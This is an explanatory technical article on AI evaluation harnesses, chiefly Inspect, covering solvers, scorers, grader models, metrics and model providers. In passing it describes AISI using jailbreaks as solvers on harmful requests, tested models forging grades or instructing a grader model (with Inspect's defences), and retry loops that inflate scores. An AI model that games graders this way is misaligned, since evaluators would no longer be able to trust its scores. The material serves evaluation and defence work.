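The simplest built-in solver, also named `generate()`, only calls that function. Inspect uses it if a task doesn't specify a solver. If the model calls a tool, `generate()` by default runs the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the model makes no more tool calls or reaches a limit. It also accepts settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning some models do before they reply.

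The function `chain()` combines several solvers into one that runs them in order. This example gives the algebra question to a model without the four options, so the sample's target is "4" instead of "B":

```python
@solver
def careful(critic=None):
    return chain(
        chain_of_thought(),
        generate(),
        self_critique(model=critic),
    )

@task
def field_degree():
    return Task(
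        dataset=csv_dataset("degrees.csv"),
        solver=careful(),
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

Suppose the model makes a natural mistake. Adding one new square root usually doubles the degree, so it multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 and answers 8. The state would then change like this:

| Step | Change to `messages` | Answer in `output` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Contains the question | None |
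| `chain_of_thought()` | Rewrites the question to ask for step-by-step reasoning | None |
| `generate()` | Adds the model's first reply | 8 |
| `self_critique()`, first call | No change; a critic model comments that √18 is 3√2 and adds nothing new | 8 |
| `self_critique()`, second call | Adds the critique as a user message, then the model's revised reply | 4 |

In the UK AI Security Institute's published code for `self_critique()`, the critic receives a new prompt with the original question and the first answer, but not the rest of the conversation or the target. If the answer is already correct, the critic should reply with a fixed sentence saying so. The tested model then receives the question, its answer and the critique, with an instruction to improve the answer or repeat it exactly.

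By default the tested model is its own critic, but `careful(critic="google/gemini-2.5-pro")` would use another model instead. If a stronger model then spots the error about √18, the score partly reflects the critic's ability. A critic can also lead the tested model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The chain makes three model calls, while plain `generate()` makes one, so an improvement may not be worth the cost.

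The example leaves out the options partly because `multiple_choice()` does not combine well with a later critique. According to the 2024 guide, that solver both calls the model and matches the letter in the reply to an option. An answer revised by a later `self_critique()` would therefore probably not count. Solvers can be combined in principle, but an evaluator still needs to check what each one requires as input and passes on.

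If a solver sets `completed` to true, Inspect skips the remaining solvers in the chain. An evaluator could save two model calls by putting a solver between `generate()` and `self_critique()` that does this when the reply is simple enough not to need a critique. Inspect can also stop a sample that exceeds a limit on messages, tokens or cost. For example, a limit of ten messages prevents an endless exchange between a model and its critic.

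Another function, `fork()`, gives several solvers their own copies of the state and runs them in parallel. It could collect five independent attempts at the degree for another solver to compare. Evaluators can also write a single solver that contains loops and conditions, and many agents in Inspect work this way.

Inspect has much less support for the probability comparisons central to lm-eval. With some providers, its `generate()` can request log-probabilities for the text a model writes. But lm-eval compares options by measuring log-probabilities for text in the prompt, and the UK AISI reference lists these as available only with vLLM, a program for running models on one's own hardware. An evaluator could probably use them to build lm-eval's method in a custom solver, but for a base model, using lm-eval would be simpler.

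### Changing the solver and keeping the test

The algebra task uses the `careful()` solver by default, but an evaluator can run the same file with `--solver generate` to see how a model does without a critique. The questions, targets and scorer stay the same, so over enough questions, a difference in accuracy should come from the solver. For this reason, UK AISI recommends writing tasks that work with any solver.

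This kind of experiment is central to safety testing. If a model fails a hacking exercise after a one-line prompt, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may not have brought it out. The effort to bring it out is called elicitation. If the model fails the same exercises with ten solvers, a tester has much better grounds for saying it can't do them than if it fails with one.

According to Husain's notes on Allaire's lecture, AISI keeps a collection of jailbreaks as solvers, and a tester inserts one into a chain just before `generate()`. The jailbreak rewrites the request, the model replies, and the scorer works as before. AISI can therefore try twenty jailbreaks on a hundred harmful requests and find which ones work without writing twenty versions of the test. Allaire said that jailbreaks don't generally improve scores on tests of abilities such as coding, because refusals are not the main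 reason models fail those tests.

Better prompts improve benchmark scores. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared five prompting methods on seven HELM benchmarks with six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini. With the best prompt, average accuracy rose by 6%, and the models' ranking changed on five benchmarks. o3 Mini, which reasons before it answers regardless of the prompt, gained less than the others. HELM's standard prompts had therefore understated the models' accuracy by different amounts.

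The other harnesses also let people vary the prompt, but less cleanly. In lm-eval the prompt is usually part of the task file, so a new strategy requires a new variant of the task. Changing the wording this way is easy, but adding a critique step is harder because lm-eval has no request type for a second turn that depends on the first.

### How much the prompt changes the score

On ARC, the choice between cloze and lettered prompts changed the scores of models from 2022 and 2023 by up to almost 25 points. Biderman and colleagues ran a second comparison, on MMLU, using the same prompt with lettered options in both versions. One version compared the probabilities of the letters, and the other compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. For the algebra question, the first would compare "A", "B", "C" and "D", and the second would compare "0", "4", "2" and "6". Mistral-7B scored 58.6%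 with letters and 48.3% with answer texts, while Falcon-7B scored 25.4% and 29.1%. The margins of error were under one point.

lm-eval itself used the answer texts for MMLU until version 0.4.0. This probably explains part of the disagreement in 2023 between lm-eval, HELM and the original MMLU code.

Some changes in set-up still have large effects on newer models' scores. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 ways. The variants changed the order of the options, the prompt format, and whether the model wrote an answer or the harness compared probabilities. Google's gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the variant. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one variant, including Mixtral-8x7B, which was 11th under the standard set-up.

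The method of obtaining the answer affected results more than the prompt format or the order of the options. On average, models answered only 31% of the questions correctly under both methods (written replies and probability comparisons), compared with 40% under all prompt formats and 60% under all option orders. Evaluators who shuffle the options but always use the same scoring method are therefore controlling for the least important of the three factors.

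Parupudi calls all 26 variants equally defensible, which seems too generous. The two that compare probabilities also hide the list of options from the model, so they change two things at once. Many MMLU questions make little sense without the list, such as one in the HELM paper that begins "Which of the following terms". A score of 31% under such conditions is a worse estimate of gemma4-31b's knowledge than 89%. The choice of variant also affects the winner less than the total of four possible winners suggests. Two models won 24 of the 26 variants between them, usually by about 100 questions or more. The other two won once each, by one question and by three.

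The models in that study are fairly small by current standards. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They extended lm-eval to alter prompts without changing the right answer, and tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. A single alteration changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful alteration of each kind:

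| Model | Typos and spacing inside the text | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score, but a harness doesn't normally introduce them. The changes in the middle column are closer to the accidental differences between harnesses, such as a stray space or line break. They lowered the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than two, so the commercial models seem much less sensitive to this kind of accident. GPT-5 did, however, lose nearly six points to paraphrasing.

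Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more fragile. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that frontier models had almost no sensitivity to the prompt on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. On 1,037 questions, these models scored 97% to 99% with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a strict answer format. A statistical test ruled out any meaningful effect, though the same test was inconclusive for small models. Scores so close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to raise them, but a prompt could still have lowered them, and none did so meaningfully.

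The prompt's format probably matters much less for a frontier model that reasons before answering an exam question than it did for the models of 2023. It still matters for smaller models and for any model that has to answer immediately.

### Can scores from different solvers be compared?

If every tester can write a solver, two labs might use very different methods to produce scores on the same Inspect task. One lab's model might have answered immediately, while the other's had three attempts and a critic. lm-eval reduces this risk by including a standard prompt in the task, so people who run it unmodified get comparable results.

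Inspect's first safeguard is that every task has a default solver, which is used when someone specifies only the task and the model. Inspect's defaults have some influence outside AISI. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of ways to mark multiple-choice tests, based its prompts on Inspect's on the grounds that Inspect is a standard framework. One study is weak evidence of a general habit, but it is consistent with what a successful default would produce.

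The second safeguard is the record of the run. The `@solver` line above a function registers it, so Inspect can log its name and arguments. For the algebra task, the log would show that the solver was `careful` and which critic it used. `chain()` also adds an entry to the transcript for each step. A reader with the logs from both labs can therefore see that only one used a critic.

A solver's name and arguments don't fully describe it, though. Two labs could have different functions called `careful`, or the same function with different versions of a prompt file called `system.txt`. The logged messages are better evidence, since they contain the prompts the model received.

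Readers should also check whether a solver used the correct answer while producing the model's answer, since the task state contains the target and a solver can call the scorer partway through to decide whether to continue. This is useful when an exercise allows several attempts. But a solver that retried the algebra question until the scorer accepted the answer would give full marks to a model that guessed 0, 2, 6 and then 4. The score would be legitimate only if the report gave the number of attempts.

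Even from perfect logs, a reader can learn only that two scores came from different methods. Someone has to rerun the test to find out what either model would have scored with the other's solver. Inspect makes this fairly easy if both labs share their code.

The right solver also depends on the purpose of the test. Biderman and colleagues advise against optimising prompts for a particular model, and ask researchers to disclose how much prompt engineering they did. This is good advice for ranking models. But a government body testing whether a model can help with a cyber attack should look for the best solver for each model, because attackers will optimise their prompts for whichever model they use. It should also report how hard it tried. To compare models, it can run the default solver on all of them as well.

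## How answers are scored

A model asked for the degree of Q(√2, √3, √18) might reply "4", "The degree is 4" or "Four, because √18 adds nothing new". All three are right, but a program that checks for an exact match with the target "4" would accept only the first. The difficulty of judging whether two wordings mean the same is called the Key Problem. Biderman and colleagues think that no solution to it is correct and that the best one depends on the test.

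Human graders are slow and expensive, so most tests rely on simple rules or on a grading model.

### Checking answers with simple rules

In Inspect, a scorer is a function that takes the task state and the target and returns a score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* guide lists about a dozen ready-made scorers. By default, `match()` checks whether the reply ends with the target, `includes()` checks whether the target appears anywhere, and `exact()` requires the whole reply to equal the target.

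Evaluators can also write their own. This one takes the last number in the reply as the answer:

```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def last_number():
    async def score(state: TaskState, target: Target) -> Score:
        numbers = re.findall(r"\d+", state.output.completion)
        answer = numbers[-1] if numbers else None
        return Score(
            value=CORRECT if answer == target.text else INCORRECT,
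            answer=answer,
            explanation=state.output.completion,
        )
    return score
```

None of these rules scores all three of the following replies correctly. The target is "4", so the first two replies are right and the third is wrong.

| Scorer | "The degree is 4" | "It is 4, since √18 = 3√2" | "4 × 2, so the degree is 8" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `exact()` | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
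| `match()` | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| `includes()` | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| `last_number()` | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The custom scorer fails on the second reply because it extracts the last number, which is the 2 in 3√2. It saves the extracted answer in the `answer` field, so anyone reading the log can see the "2" and find the fault.

Evaluators usually tell the model to finish with "ANSWER:" and its answer, which `answer()` then extracts. For lettered options, `choice()` marks the reply and accounts for any shuffling of the options. If a reply lacks the format that `answer()` requires, Inspect marks it incorrect and labels it `invalid_response_format`. The score therefore partly measures whether the model follows instructions, but evaluators can count the labels to see how much this affects the score.

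`math()` compares the values of mathematical expressions, so it can accept a fraction written in a different form. The UK AI Security Institute's tutorial instead uses a custom scorer that prompts a model to judge whether two expressions, such as `2x+3` and `3+2x`, are equivalent. A scorer can also check what the model did rather than what it replied. The institute's *Multiple Scorers* guide includes one that checks the container for a file the model was supposed to create.

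A scorer can follow its rules correctly and still give a wrong score if the answer key is flawed. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) examined 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and attempts to repair such tests. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, includes wrong options written by a language model, and some of its questions ended up with more than one right answer, so a scorer can mark a correct reply to them wrong.

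### When a model grades the answer

OpenAI Evals has standard templates for both methods. The basic templates compare the reply with the ideal answer, using a match, a substring or a fuzzy match, and the model-graded templates use a model to judge the reply (OpenAI, 2024). One model-graded test uses 194 problems from the Spider dataset to check whether a model can write database queries. The grader reads each query without running it and, according to the test's disclaimer, may reject correct queries or accept wrong ones. Running the query would be more reliable, and HELM has metrics that do this for other database tests.

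lm-eval leaves model grading to its users. None of the built-in scorers in EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* guide calls a grading model, though EleutherAI's *lm_eval.scorers* page shows how to write one that does.

Inspect's main model-graded scorer is `model_graded_qa()`. Its prompt contains the question, the reply and the target, and instructs the grader model to reason before giving a grade of C (correct) or I (incorrect). The target can be an answer or guidance, such as "The answer should name Paris". An option allows partial credit. A narrower version, `model_graded_fact()`, checks only whether the reply contains a given fact.

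By default, Inspect has the tested model grade its own answers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* guide. This is convenient for a first trial but a poor default for comparing models, because each model then has a different grader, and a weak model may also be a weak grader. Giving the grader the target answer reduces the problem, since it then has to compare two answers instead of solving the question. OpenAI recommends a separate grader. Inspect lets evaluators choose one, and they can also make a run fail if no grader is specified.

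The tested model's text also becomes part of the grader's prompt, so a reply could include a fake grade or tell the grader to mark it correct. Inspect has three defences:

- It uses the last grade in the grader's output, so a fake grade that the grader quotes earlier doesn't count.
- It surrounds the reply with markers containing a random code. It creates the code after the tested model has replied, so the model can't forge a marker with the right code.
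- It alters text in the reply that imitates the markers used in older templates.

Because the random code makes every grading prompt different, Inspect can't reuse stored grades, and grading the same reply twice may give different results. Graders also often run at a temperature above zero, which makes borderline grades vary. Evaluators can set the temperature to zero for models that allow it, although some variation may remain.

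Inspect can also use a panel of graders, accepting a grade only if more than half of the panel gives it. If one of three graders answers C, another answers I and the third writes something unreadable, the sample gets no score.

### How often model graders are wrong

Balepur and colleagues provide recent evidence on how well models make such judgments. Their toolkit, which runs on Inspect, uses models to find flaws in exam questions, so it is not a direct test of grading answers. But in one task close to the Key Problem, a model saw only the options of a multiple-choice question and guessed the question. A judge then decided whether the guess meant the same as the real question.

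On 271 such pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 82% of the time, the best result among 23 models. Always giving the more common label would have scored 64%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.61. Some small models did much worse. Qwen-3 4B agreed with the human label only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is common. On a second task, finding writing errors in exams for students, Gemma-3 27B agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. But 93% of the labels were "not flawed", and the model's kappa was 0.02, so it was almost useless as a judge. Anyone checking a grader should therefore measure separately how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

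These figures probably overstate the errors of a good grader in 2026. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and comparing a short reply with a target is often easier than comparing two questions. The human labels were also imperfect, since a second annotator agreed with the first just over 80% of the time on some tasks.

Still, moderate error rates distort results. Suppose a grader is right 82% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. A model that gets 90% of the questions right would then score 0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 75.6%, and one that gets 60% right would score 56.4%. The measured gap would be about 19 points instead of 30, and adding more questions would not correct the error. OpenAI advises checking a grader against human judgments before using it on a large scale.

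### Scoring saved replies again

Inspect keeps the model's replies in its log, so an evaluator who finds a fault in a scorer can mark them again without calling the tested model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* guide gives commands like this one:

```bash
inspect score ./logs/algebra.eval --scorer match
```

By default, Inspect writes a new file and keeps the old scores alongside the new ones. A short Python loop can apply several graders to one log. Because the replies are identical, any difference between the results comes from the graders. An evaluator could mark 100 of the replies by hand and choose the grader that agrees best with those marks. With the `--no-score` option, Inspect collects the replies and leaves the scoring for later.

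Rescoring can't show what the model would have written if the prompt had asked for a clearer format. It also lets an evaluator try several scorers and report the most favorable score, so published results should list the scorers the evaluator tried.

In lm-eval, filters provide a similar separation. A filter processes the raw replies before scoring, for example by extracting the number after "The answer is". EleutherAI's *Filters* guide has an example with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in which the model writes 64 solutions to each problem. lm-eval then calculates three accuracies from the same solutions, using the first solution alone, the most common answer among the first eight, and the most common among all 64. A task can also have a strict filter and a lenient one, and the gap between the two results gives an idea of how many marks the model lost through formatting. lm-eval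 can also save the replies with its `--log_samples` option.

### From scores to a metric

A scorer marks one sample, and a metric summarises many scores. Inspect keeps the two separate, so an evaluator can use the same scorer with different metrics. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* guide, Inspect converts correct answers to 1, partly correct answers to 0.5, and incorrect or missing answers to 0. The conversion can surprise people who write their own scorers, because if a scorer returns the word "pass", Inspect's default settings convert it to 0.

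Accuracy also depends on which samples count. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, an unreadable reply from the tested model can count as wrong, but an unreadable grade from the grader removes the sample from the calculation. This avoids penalizing the model for the grader's failure, but it can make the reported accuracy misleading. For example, if a grader marks 60 replies correct and 30 incorrect, and fails on 10, Inspect reports 60 out of 90, or 67%. The true figure would be 60% if those 10 replies were all wrong. Inspect records how many samples went unscored, and a report should include that number.

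A task can have several scorers, or one scorer that returns several values, such as whether a reply is correct and whether it is short enough. `multi_scorer()` combines the marks of several scorers into one. `cascade()` tries cheap scorers first and calls an expensive grader only for replies they haven't accepted. The first scorer in a cascade has to be strict. `exact()` would suit the algebra question, but `includes()` would accept the wrong reply "4 × 2, so the degree is 8" without calling the grader.

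In lm-eval, a metric's definition can change while its name stays the same. Biderman and colleagues describe normalising log-likelihoods by the number of bytes, but according to EleutherAI's *Metrics* page, `acc_norm` divides by the number of characters. The per-byte version is now called `acc_bytes`. The two metrics can differ when the options contain accented letters or symbols such as √, which use more than one byte.

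### HELM's seven kinds of metric

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* applies seven kinds of metric to the same 16 core tests:

| Kind | What HELM measures |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The usual measure for each test, such as exact match or word overlap |
| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the text contains typos or similar changes |
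| Fairness | Accuracy when the text uses another dialect or mentions another social group, and differences in accuracy between groups |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's text mentions groups or links them with, for example, professions |
| Toxicity | The share of replies that an automatic classifier, the Perspective API, labels toxic |
| Efficiency | The time a request takes, and the estimated emissions from training the model |

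To measure calibration, HELM sorts the answers into ten equal-sized groups by the probability the model gave them. If the model gave the answers in one group an average probability of 0.9 but got only 70% of them right, the group's error is 0.2. HELM averages these errors over the ten groups. It also reports accuracy on the 10% of questions where the model was most confident, to show whether a user could rely on those answers.

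HELM measures robustness by testing a model on several versions of a question and counting only its worst result. A model that fails on one misspelt version therefore gets no credit for answering the original correctly.

The bias metric counts words. If a model's replies contain five male words and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. Each share differs from one half by 0.214, which is the bias score. The count is easy to reproduce but crude, because it ignores how the text describes people.

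HELM's developers measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of test and metric. Most of the others made no sense, such as measuring the toxicity of a one-letter reply.

In the 2022 results, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, so the extra metrics added little for many models. One important exception was TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. It was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, with 72.6%, but it fell to 38.9% when the text was altered. Calibration was even harder to predict from accuracy, because more accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA.

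Inspect leaves these choices to the person who writes the test. Its built-in metrics are mostly statistical summaries, such as means and standard errors, and include no standard measure of toxicity or calibration. Some of HELM's measures are easy to add. If the dataset records the dialect of each question, `grouped(accuracy(), "dialect")` reports accuracy for each dialect. An evaluator could also run a toxicity scorer on an old log. Robustness is harder to add afterwards because it requires new replies to altered questions. HELM's fixed list therefore protects against forgetting a measure that an Inspect user would have to think of before the run.

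### Uncertainty over questions

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly would probably not get exactly 60 on another 100 questions of the same kind. The standard error estimates how far such a score typically is from the model's average over all questions of that kind:

standard error = s / √n

The standard error of the mean score is s / √n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the scores. For 60 ones and 40 zeros, s is about 0.492, so the standard error is 0.492 / 10, or about 0.049. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the mean, from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

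Inspect and lm-eval both report standard errors by default for most tests. Biderman and colleagues describe lm-eval's as bootstrapped. To bootstrap, a program draws 100 scores at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this thousands of times and measures how much the averages vary. According to EleutherAI's current documentation, lm-eval uses the formula above for simple averages and bootstraps everything else. For accuracy, the two methods give almost the same result.

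The formula is misleading for extreme scores. If a model gets ten out of ten, the standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. For such scores, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide recommends the Wilson interval, which for ten out of ten runs from 72% to 100%.

It also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the 100 questions are about 20 passages, with five questions on each, and a model always gets all five right or all five wrong. The test then contains only 20 independent results, and the standard error is about 0.11 instead of 0.049. Inspect can correct for this if the evaluator specifies which questions belong together, as in `stderr(cluster="passage")`.

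### Repeated runs and reducers

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Inspect calls each repetition of a dataset an epoch, and a reducer combines the scores from all epochs into one score per sample. Suppose a model tries a hacking exercise ten times and succeeds three times:

| Reducer | Result | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `mean` | 0.3 | The average score (the default) |
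| `mode` | 0 | The most common score |
| `max` | 1 | The best score |
| `at_least_2` | 1 | Whether at least two attempts succeeded |
| `pass_at_5` | 0.917 | The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds |
| `pass_k_2` | 0.067 | The chance that two attempts both succeed |

The same ten attempts can therefore produce almost any score, and a result means little without the name of the reducer.

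The figure for `pass_at_5` comes from a formula known as pass@k. With n attempts, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. A simpler estimate, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.83, but this method underestimates the chance on average.

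For a safety test, pass@k is often more relevant because an attacker may be able to try many times and needs to succeed only once. `pass_k` is more useful for judging whether a model is reliable enough for routine work.

lm-eval can also repeat questions and calculate pass@k, but its guide gives `take_first` as the default reduction. An evaluator who asks for 64 repeats and changes nothing else would pay for 64 replies and score only one.

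Repeated runs measure something different from the standard error over questions. Biderman and colleagues chart the results of several OpenAI and Anthropic models on the GPQA science questions, first from single runs and then with confidence intervals from ten runs. The two charts suggest very different conclusions about which models are better.

For example, two models could both average 60% on 100 questions. The first always gets the same 60 right and the other 40 wrong, while the second has a 60% chance of getting each question right.

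| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical change in accuracy between runs | None | About 5 points |
| Standard error over questions, one run | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Standard error over questions, ten runs averaged | 0.049 | About 0.015 |

Repeating the test gives the evaluator no new information about the first model, whose score could still change with different questions, but it removes most of the uncertainty about the second. Real models fall between these two, so an evaluator needs several runs and enough questions.

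By default, Inspect correctly averages each question's scores before it calculates the standard error. If an evaluator turns off the reducers, the ordinary metrics receive all 1,000 scores separately. The first model's standard error would then appear to be about 0.015, although the test has only 100 different questions.

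## How models from different providers are called

An Inspect user can run the algebra task on another company's model, with the same solver and scorer, by changing `--model openai/gpt-6-luna` to `--model anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5`. The part before the slash names the provider, which is the company's API or the local program that runs the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Using Models* guide lists 25 built-in providers, including nine AI companies' own APIs and seven programs for running models locally.

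This makes large comparisons practical. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an experiment in Inspect in which one agent design attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times with each of nine models from two developers, 6,390 attempts in all. If each developer's API had needed a separate agent, it would have been hard to distinguish differences between the models from differences between the agents.

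The same code doesn't guarantee the same test conditions, though. Companies accept different settings, use different defaults and block different requests.

### One call in Inspect

When a solver calls `generate()`, Inspect calls a method of the same name on the model. An evaluator can also call it directly:

```python
output = await get_model().generate(
    input=[ChatMessageUser(content=question)],
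    tools=[python()],
    config=GenerateConfig(max_tokens=4000),
)
```

The input is a list of messages, each of type system, user, assistant (the model's replies) or tool (the results of tool calls). Here the list contains one user message with the algebra question. The call also gives the model a tool for running Python and limits the reply to 4,000 tokens.

The provider's code in Inspect translates all this into the format that the company's API expects. That format can differ between models from the same company. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* guide, Inspect by default uses OpenAI's Chat Completions API for GPT-4 models and its newer Responses API for GPT-5 and later. For several services that can't handle tools, Inspect can describe the tools in the prompt and look for a tool call in the model's text, but this works less reliably.

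Inspect converts each reply into a `ModelOutput`, which contains the text, any tool calls, the number of tokens used and a stop reason. The stop reason shows, for example, whether the model finished normally, reached the length limit or had its reply blocked. If the provider returns the model's reasoning, Inspect stores it separately from the answer. A scorer can therefore read `output.completion` without knowing which provider it came from.

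The provider's code can also save the original request and response in the transcript, as a `ModelCall`. An auditor can use these to check what Inspect sent. But the saved request isn't always complete. For Claude models reached through the reseller OpenRouter, Inspect adds some caching instructions after saving the request.

### Giving models different roles

A test can involve several models. Inspect lets a task refer to each by its role, such as `grader` or `red_team`, and the evaluator chooses the models at run time:

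```bash
inspect eval algebra.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna \
  --model-role grader=google/gemini-3.6-flash
```

Inside a scorer, `get_model(role="grader")` returns the Gemini model. The built-in model-graded scorers look for this role automatically. Each role can have its own settings, so a grader could reason briefly while the tested model reasons at length. In a contest between an attacker and a defender, an evaluator can swap the two models without editing the task.

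If nobody assigns the role, `get_model()` normally returns the tested model. If a scorer calls `get_model()` while Inspect is still constructing the task, the assigned roles may not be available yet, and the tested model could end up grading itself without raising an error. The UK AI Security Institute advises making the call inside the function that does the scoring. Adding `required=True` turns a missing role into an error.

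### Private and unreleased models

A tester may receive a model that no built-in provider supports. If the developer offers an API that works like OpenAI's, the tester needs only its address, a key and a model name that begins with `openai-api/`. Otherwise, the tester can write a provider. Its main part looks like this:

```python
class LabAPI(ModelAPI):
    async def generate(self, input, tools, tool_choice, config):
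        request = to_lab_format(input, tools, tool_choice, config)
        response = await self.client.create(**request)
        call = ModelCall.create(request=request, response=response)
        return to_model_output(response), call

@modelapi(name="lab")
def lab():
    return LabAPI
```

The tester writes the two conversion functions and a short `__init__` method that opens the connection. After that, `--model lab/secret-model` works with existing tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs* guide explains how to put the provider in a separate Python package, so a government can keep the connection code private without maintaining its own version of Inspect. The institute's *Extensions* guide describes how to route requests through a server that holds the real API key, so Inspect never has it.

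Inspect often uses a model's name to determine how to build a request, which is a weakness when an unreleased model has a code name that reveals little about it. Inspect's documentation gives the example of a model called `pillow`, accessed through LiteLLM, a program that offers many providers through one interface. The operator can have `pillow` treated as similar to Claude Opus 5.5. That guess could be wrong if the new model accepts different settings, so a tester should confirm the settings with the developer.

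### Models on the tester's own hardware

A tester can run an open-weight model locally through vLLM or Hugging Face's Transformers library. Inspect can start a vLLM server itself or connect to one already running. Running the model locally lets the tester control which version is used and keep the questions away from outside companies.

Access to the weights also lets researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers use them to look for signs of deception, for example, that the written answer doesn't reveal. With the Hugging Face provider, `-M hidden_states=true` adds activations to the output. Inspect writes them to the log as text, and Llama-3.1-8B produces about 135,000 of them per token, or 135 million for a 1,000-token reply.

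Another provider, TransformerLens, lets researchers change activations while the model runs. It doesn't support tool calls, so it can't directly run the hacking agent from Inspect's documentation.

None of this works through an ordinary commercial API, which returns text but not activations. To study a closed model this way, a tester would need the developer to share the weights or run the tester's code on its own machines.

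### How the older harnesses connect to models

lm-eval grew up around models that researchers could run themselves. According to the LM Evaluation Harness' *LM Base Class* page, each model class must provide three methods. Two calculate log-likelihoods, and the third takes a prompt and returns text. Unlike Inspect's `ModelOutput`, that text comes without a stop reason or structured tool calls. If a company's safety filter returns an empty reply, lm-eval may therefore mark it wrong like any other bad answer.

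The two harnesses also treat the same local model differently by default. Chat models expect special markers around each message, which a chat template adds. Inspect's Hugging Face provider uses the model's template if there is one, while lm-eval users have to request it with `--apply_chat_template`. The Inspect provider also samples tokens at random by default, while lm-eval's text method takes the most probable token unless its settings enable sampling. These differences alone could give the same model different scores on the same questions.

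In HELM, the adapter creates a request in a common format, and a service-specific Python class called a client translates it for that service. HELM also separates a model from its deployments, the places where it is available. A Llama model might have one deployment at the hosting company Together AI and another on local hardware. The benchmark definition doesn't specify a deployment, and if the user specifies only the model, HELM selects a default deployment as it prepares the run.

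Because HELM chooses the deployment late, a benchmark can outlast a hosting service: someone only has to add another deployment. But if the default changes, the same short command may later reach a different host. The saved run specification records which deployment HELM used. Inspect usually makes the choice explicit, because the model's name includes a prefix such as `together/` or `hf/`.

OpenAI Evals could test other companies' models through completion functions, such as a 30-line one for Claude 3 Opus, but users had to supply the code. The later hosted platform made this easier. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* lists Google, Anthropic, Together and Fireworks as available providers, and users could connect their own endpoint if it imitated OpenAI's chat API. The platform didn't support tool calls for external models, so it was of little use for comparing agents.

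### Why missing log-probabilities matter

lm-eval's multiple-choice method needs the probability of answers that the model did not write, such as "rays of sunlight" in the question about leaves. A local model can provide this. So can some completion endpoints, an older type of API that continues a piece of text.

A chat endpoint instead takes messages and returns a new reply. At best it also returns probabilities for the tokens in that reply, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. This might be enough to compare the letters A to D, but it doesn't give the probability of a longer answer that the model never wrote. The LM Evaluation Harness's *API Model Backend* guide therefore restricts log-likelihood and multiple-choice tasks to completion endpoints.

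Many commercial models provide no log-probabilities at all. GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning* guide, and Meta's API doesn't support them. Evaluators then have to score the answer the model writes, so the score depends more on the prompt's format and on the rule for extracting the answer. Biderman and colleagues note that for tests that need the probabilities, evaluators can only trust the developer's own figures. They add that running large sets of tests through paid APIs is expensive, especially for independent researchers.

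The loss is fairly small for testing frontier models, which usually reason before they answer, but much larger for research on base models. Inspect has `perplexity()` and `target_perplexity()` scorers for base models, but these need a model served by vLLM, either directly or through Amazon's SageMaker.

### The same setting can have different effects

Inspect puts every provider's settings in one list, but many work with only some providers. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model* reference includes these:

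| Setting | Purpose | Providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `seed` | Makes random choices easier to repeat | OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Groq, Hugging Face, vLLM |
| `logit_bias` | Makes chosen tokens more or less likely | OpenAI, Grok, vLLM |
| `logprobs` | Returns log-probabilities for the reply | OpenAI, Grok, Together AI, Hugging Face, llama-cpp-python, vLLM, SGLang |
| `response_schema` | Requests a reply in a fixed structure | OpenAI, Google, Mistral, vLLM, SGLang |

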